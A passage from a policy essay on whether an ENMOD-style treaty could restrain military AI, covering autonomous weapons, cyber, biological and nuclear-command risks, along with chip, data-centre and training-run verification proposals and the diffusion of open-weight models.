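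*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Russia adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States argued that better guidance and recognition could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If so, a ban might keep less accurate weapons in use. This is a reasonable argument against a total ban, but a weaker one against requiring weapons to be predictable, since an unpredictable weapon is unlikely to be precise.

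The two governments' actions in September also weaken their claim about existing law. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority supported a non-binding draft, but that both governments proposed late changes and deletions. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, found that they had removed wording about weapons working predictably and reliably, ethics, and human review of the targets that AI selects. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also highlights the loss of human review. Each government brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

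If existing law already required these things, there would have been little harm in repeating them in a non-binding text. The lawyers may have feared that courts or allies would later treat the words as a new standard, but that fear makes sense only if the words add something to the law, as the other side says. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has similar provisions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, and by late September no new version had appeared.

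### What ENMOD's design would mean for AI

ENMOD bans hostile environmental modification only when its effects exceed a threshold. It does not restrict development, it protects peaceful use, and it has no inspectors. Each of these terms was tolerable because weather weapons hardly worked.

If preparing to use a weapon is slow and visible, other states get some warning before a ban on its use is broken. Rainmaking would require a government to assemble aircraft and wait for the right season. Many drones that need a person's approval to strike could attack without it after a software update, or perhaps a change of setting. A state that had obeyed a ban on use for years could therefore break it within hours. Its opponents would know this, so they would keep the same option ready.

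Banning development would remove that option, but the ban would be hard to define. An engineer who teaches a drone to recognise a vehicle under jamming has built most of what is needed for one that chooses the vehicle as a target on its own. Civilian work overlaps with weapons development in the same way, and a promise like ENMOD's to protect peaceful use would cover the companies that supply the Pentagon's models.

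Autonomous weapons are harder to restrain than weather weapons on nearly every factor that Scharre and Lamberth use to explain why arms control succeeds. Their military value is high and rising. Many people find it repugnant for a machine to decide whom to kill, and the Pope has spoken against it, but soldiers under attack may care more about whether the drone works. It is also hard to write a clear rule that armies could follow in wartime. A requirement that an operator confirm each target would fail when an enemy jams the radio link, which is when armies most want autonomy.

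The other capabilities have different weaknesses as candidates for a ban. Cyberattacks are useful, cause far less horror than weapons do, and are within reach of dozens of states as well as criminals. Biological weapons horrify people, and governments banned them long ago, but the Soviet Union violated the ban. An AI that can launch nuclear weapons is, on most factors, the best candidate. It would terrify almost everyone, a country with missile submarines hardly needs it, the rule is easy to state, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But a ban would be hard to verify, because the evidence would be inside some of the most secret computers in the world.

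### A one-sentence ban

A short exercise shows how much of ENMOD's design carries over. Replace environmental modification with AI, and the ban might read:

> No party shall make hostile use of artificial intelligence that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects as a means of harming another party.

Suppose the three adjectives keep their ENMOD meanings: several hundred square kilometres, about a season, or serious harm.

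| Capability | What the sentence would forbid | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Perhaps a large campaign, if lawyers judged it as a whole | Building and fielding them, most single strikes, and strikes that a person nominally approves |
| Cyberattack | An AI-run attack that cuts off a region's power in winter | Spying, planting access for later, and ordinary code that exploits a flaw found by AI |
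| Nuclear command | A nuclear attack launched by AI | Connecting AI to the launch system, and any advice it gives to leaders |
| Biological weapons | Releasing a pathogen that AI designed, which is already illegal | Designing it, and spreading a model that can help |

Area is almost useless as a test for autonomous weapons. If a small drone's warhead is dangerous within 10 metres, it affects about 314 square metres, and an army would need nearly a million separate strikes to cover 300 square kilometres. Even a campaign with larger bombs could fall short. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 13,000 American strikes on Iran damaged everything within 50 metres, they would together have covered about 100 square kilometres.

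The remaining term, "severe", would make the clause either too broad or too narrow. If it covers any serious harm to human life, killing one person qualifies, so the clause would outlaw every autonomous weapon that kills anyone, and no country with a major army would sign it. If "severe" means large-scale harm, a single strike would never qualify, and lawyers would have to argue about whether to count strikes together. Whether ENMOD covered Operation Popeye would have depended on the same question of whether to judge each flight separately or the campaign as a whole.

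The words "as a means of harming" create another gap. In a weather attack the flood does the damage, but in a drone attack the explosive does it and the software only chooses where. A government could argue that its AI was never the means of harm. Its case would be stronger if a person had approved the target, even after only 20 seconds.

A nuclear attack would meet all three conditions, but the violation would begin only at launch, when a complaint to the UN would be too late. A useful rule for nuclear command would have to stop governments from connecting AI to the launch system in peacetime.

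The sentence adds almost nothing for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, including those that AI designs. The convention does not cover the AI model itself, which is neither a germ nor equipment built to spread one, so a company could release a dangerous model without any state breaking either rule.

No single addition to the treaty's text would close all four gaps. Autonomous weapons need a rule about how people approve targets, and nuclear command systems need a limit on what engineers may connect to them. The cyber gap is the hardest to close, because defenders also have to find security flaws to repair them, and no government is likely to promise that its spies will stop looking for them.

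### Why dual-use technology is hard to check

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to control some technologies but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) explain the difference by how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

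The two properties matter because inspection has a cost. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch a cheat. If the technology runs through everything an army does, a close look also shows them the army's other secrets. Let D be the least intrusive inspection that would reliably detect cheating, and S the most intrusive one that the inspected state could safely allow. A verifiable agreement is possible only if:

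D ≤ S

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access to catch violations. When the technology is deeply integrated into a country's military and economy, the country can safely allow less access. If both are true, any inspection close enough to catch violations is too intrusive to be safe. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies and found that agreements followed this pattern.

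Military cloud seeding is hard to distinguish from civilian cloud seeding because both use the same flares. But it was never closely integrated with other military activities. Foreign inspectors at the base in Thailand could have watched crews load cartridges and learned little about the rest of the American war effort, provided they stayed away from the reconnaissance jets' other work. ENMOD could therefore have included some inspection with a tolerable loss of secrecy, but the superpowers chose to leave it out.

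Military AI has both problems. A chip that trains a chatbot can train a targeting model, and a model that sorts satellite pictures of crops can learn to sort pictures of tanks. The Pentagon has also built Maven into the work of every regional command. A Chinese inspector who examined it closely enough to confirm that people choose the targets would learn what American sensors can see and how fast American forces can react. The operator could also install different software once the inspector had left, so the check might be out of date the same day.

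### Proposals for checking chips, data centres and training

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by checking the hardware. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some use security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The idea is that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Much of the equipment still needs development, and the scheme covers operations that use thousands of high-end chips.

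Keeping track of the chips would be the simplest step. A chip can carry a secret key and answer a coded message from a server whose location is known. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer returns after time t, the chip's distance d from the server is at most:

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That can show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is not in Beijing, but it gives no information about what the chip is computing. The method also misses older chips without the feature and the cheap processors that guide drones.

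Data centres are easier to find. A hundred thousand chips of the kind common in 2024 need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. But from outside, a data centre used to develop new medicines looks the same as one used to develop cyberweapons.

To learn more, inspectors would have to check the training itself. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the data and code. An inspector could then pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it, and see whether the result matches the stored fingerprint. If a fraction f of the stretches breaks the rules and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

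P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the stretches are in violation, 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. A trusted machine on the developer's premises could repeat the checked stretches, so the inspector would not need to take the model away. This would make D and S more compatible than an ordinary inspection could.

However, the method depends on knowing about all the chips, which is harder for smaller training runs. The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, about what a good data-centre chip of 2023 achieved in practice.

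| Task | Operations | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| The same run on a small cluster | 10^26 | 1,000 | 8 years |
| Training run 100 times smaller | 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 days |
| Adapting a finished model | 10^21 | 8 | 4 days |

A cluster large enough to train a model with 10^26 operations quickly would be hard to hide, and a 1,000-chip cluster would take years. But eight chips are enough to adapt a finished model to a new purpose, and they draw about as much power as an electric car charger. A fixed limit on training also weakens with time. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a cautious figure among published estimates, then a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. The 1,000-chip cluster could then train it in under four months.

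These proposals therefore suit an agreement on how fast companies build the most powerful general models, which is what the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had in mind. Such an agreement might slow AI for cyberattack and biological weapons, because both benefit from the most capable models. It would do little about autonomous weapons, because software that recognises tanks can be small enough to run on a drone. It also wouldn't address nuclear command, where the main concern is how a few computers are connected.

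For autonomous weapons, a better approach is to check the records of attacks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) suggested that armies keep a sealed record of the human decision behind each attack and give an outside body a coded fingerprint of it, which would not reveal the contents. After a suspicious strike, the body could ask to see that record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. The army would not have to reveal its software or its other operations.

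The record could also include how long the operator took. But an army could run a second, unrecorded mode, and wreckage from a strike rarely shows which mode was on. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that observers can see from outside, such as a drone's size or range. Such limits would be easier to check, but they would restrict drones that people control just as much as those that choose their own targets.

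### How many countries a deal would need

ENMOD needed two governments to agree on a text, because few others had the money to explore the techniques. AI spreads more quickly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reported a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

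Negotiating a treaty takes much longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. ENMOD took nearly three years from the Moscow summit to the first signatures, and another 17 months to enter into force. The CCW's experts have two years just to draft a text. If the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity stays the same, models with an ability that only closed ones have today will be available to download by the middle of 2027, more than a year before the experts finish. A treaty covering only the countries with the leading companies would then have to restrain a model that any government could already have.

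Military power spreads more slowly than these lags suggest. A benchmark measures only the model, but an army also needs chips to run it, data from its sensors, and staff who can connect it to weapons. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, which Raschka's comparison leaves out. Still, a country that could never have trained such a model can now start from a finished one.

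The number of countries a deal needs depends on what it limits. Very few countries have companies that can produce a leading open-weight model, so the United States, China and a handful of others could in principle agree to test models before releasing the weights. They would have to agree before a dangerous model is released, because nobody can recall the copies. A ban on using an AI capability in war would need every country that can download a model with that capability. A ban on using autonomous weapons would have to include Ukraine, Israel and Turkey as well as the largest powers, and some of these countries are at war or expect to be.

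Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would avoid the veto. Some campaigners were already calling for this before the conference ended, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), and governments did it for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty among willing states could define human control and put pressure on suppliers in those countries. But the governments that most want autonomous weapons would stay out, and a member that came to fear invasion could leave, as some have left the mine treaty. Brazil's ambassador, one of the sponsors of binding rules, urged compromise in Geneva because he thought ending the talks without an agreement would be worse.

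### Human control of nuclear weapons

The closest the United States and China have come to an agreement on military AI is a single sentence about nuclear weapons. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had pressed China and Russia to match it.

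The statement is not a treaty, it does not define human control, and neither side can check what the other does. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, a second program recommends immediate retaliation, and the president has six minutes to choose. A human still makes the decision, but relies on information from software and has no time to question it.

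The promise was easy for both governments to make, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Washington's 1972 pledge not to modify an enemy's climate was easy in the same way. But unlike climate modification, an automatic launch system is possible with existing technology, so a promise not to build one rules out a real option.

The United States and China have done little together since Lima, and neither has published definitions or checks that would turn the Lima sentence into a rule. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain,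 the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration that 35 countries endorsed.

Checking compliance would be difficult even between governments that trusted each other. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year to count missiles and warheads. It gave them no access to the software that would carry a launch order. No nuclear power is likely to grant that access, because it could help an enemy block or forge an order.

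The nuclear powers could still make the promise more precise without letting others inspect their computers. Each could declare that no launch order can go out unless at least two people act separately to send it, and describe in general terms how its procedures ensure this. Seven more governments would have to join China and the United States for the rule to cover every nuclear arsenal. Outsiders couldn't verify the declarations, but officers who train on the procedures would know if a declaration was false.
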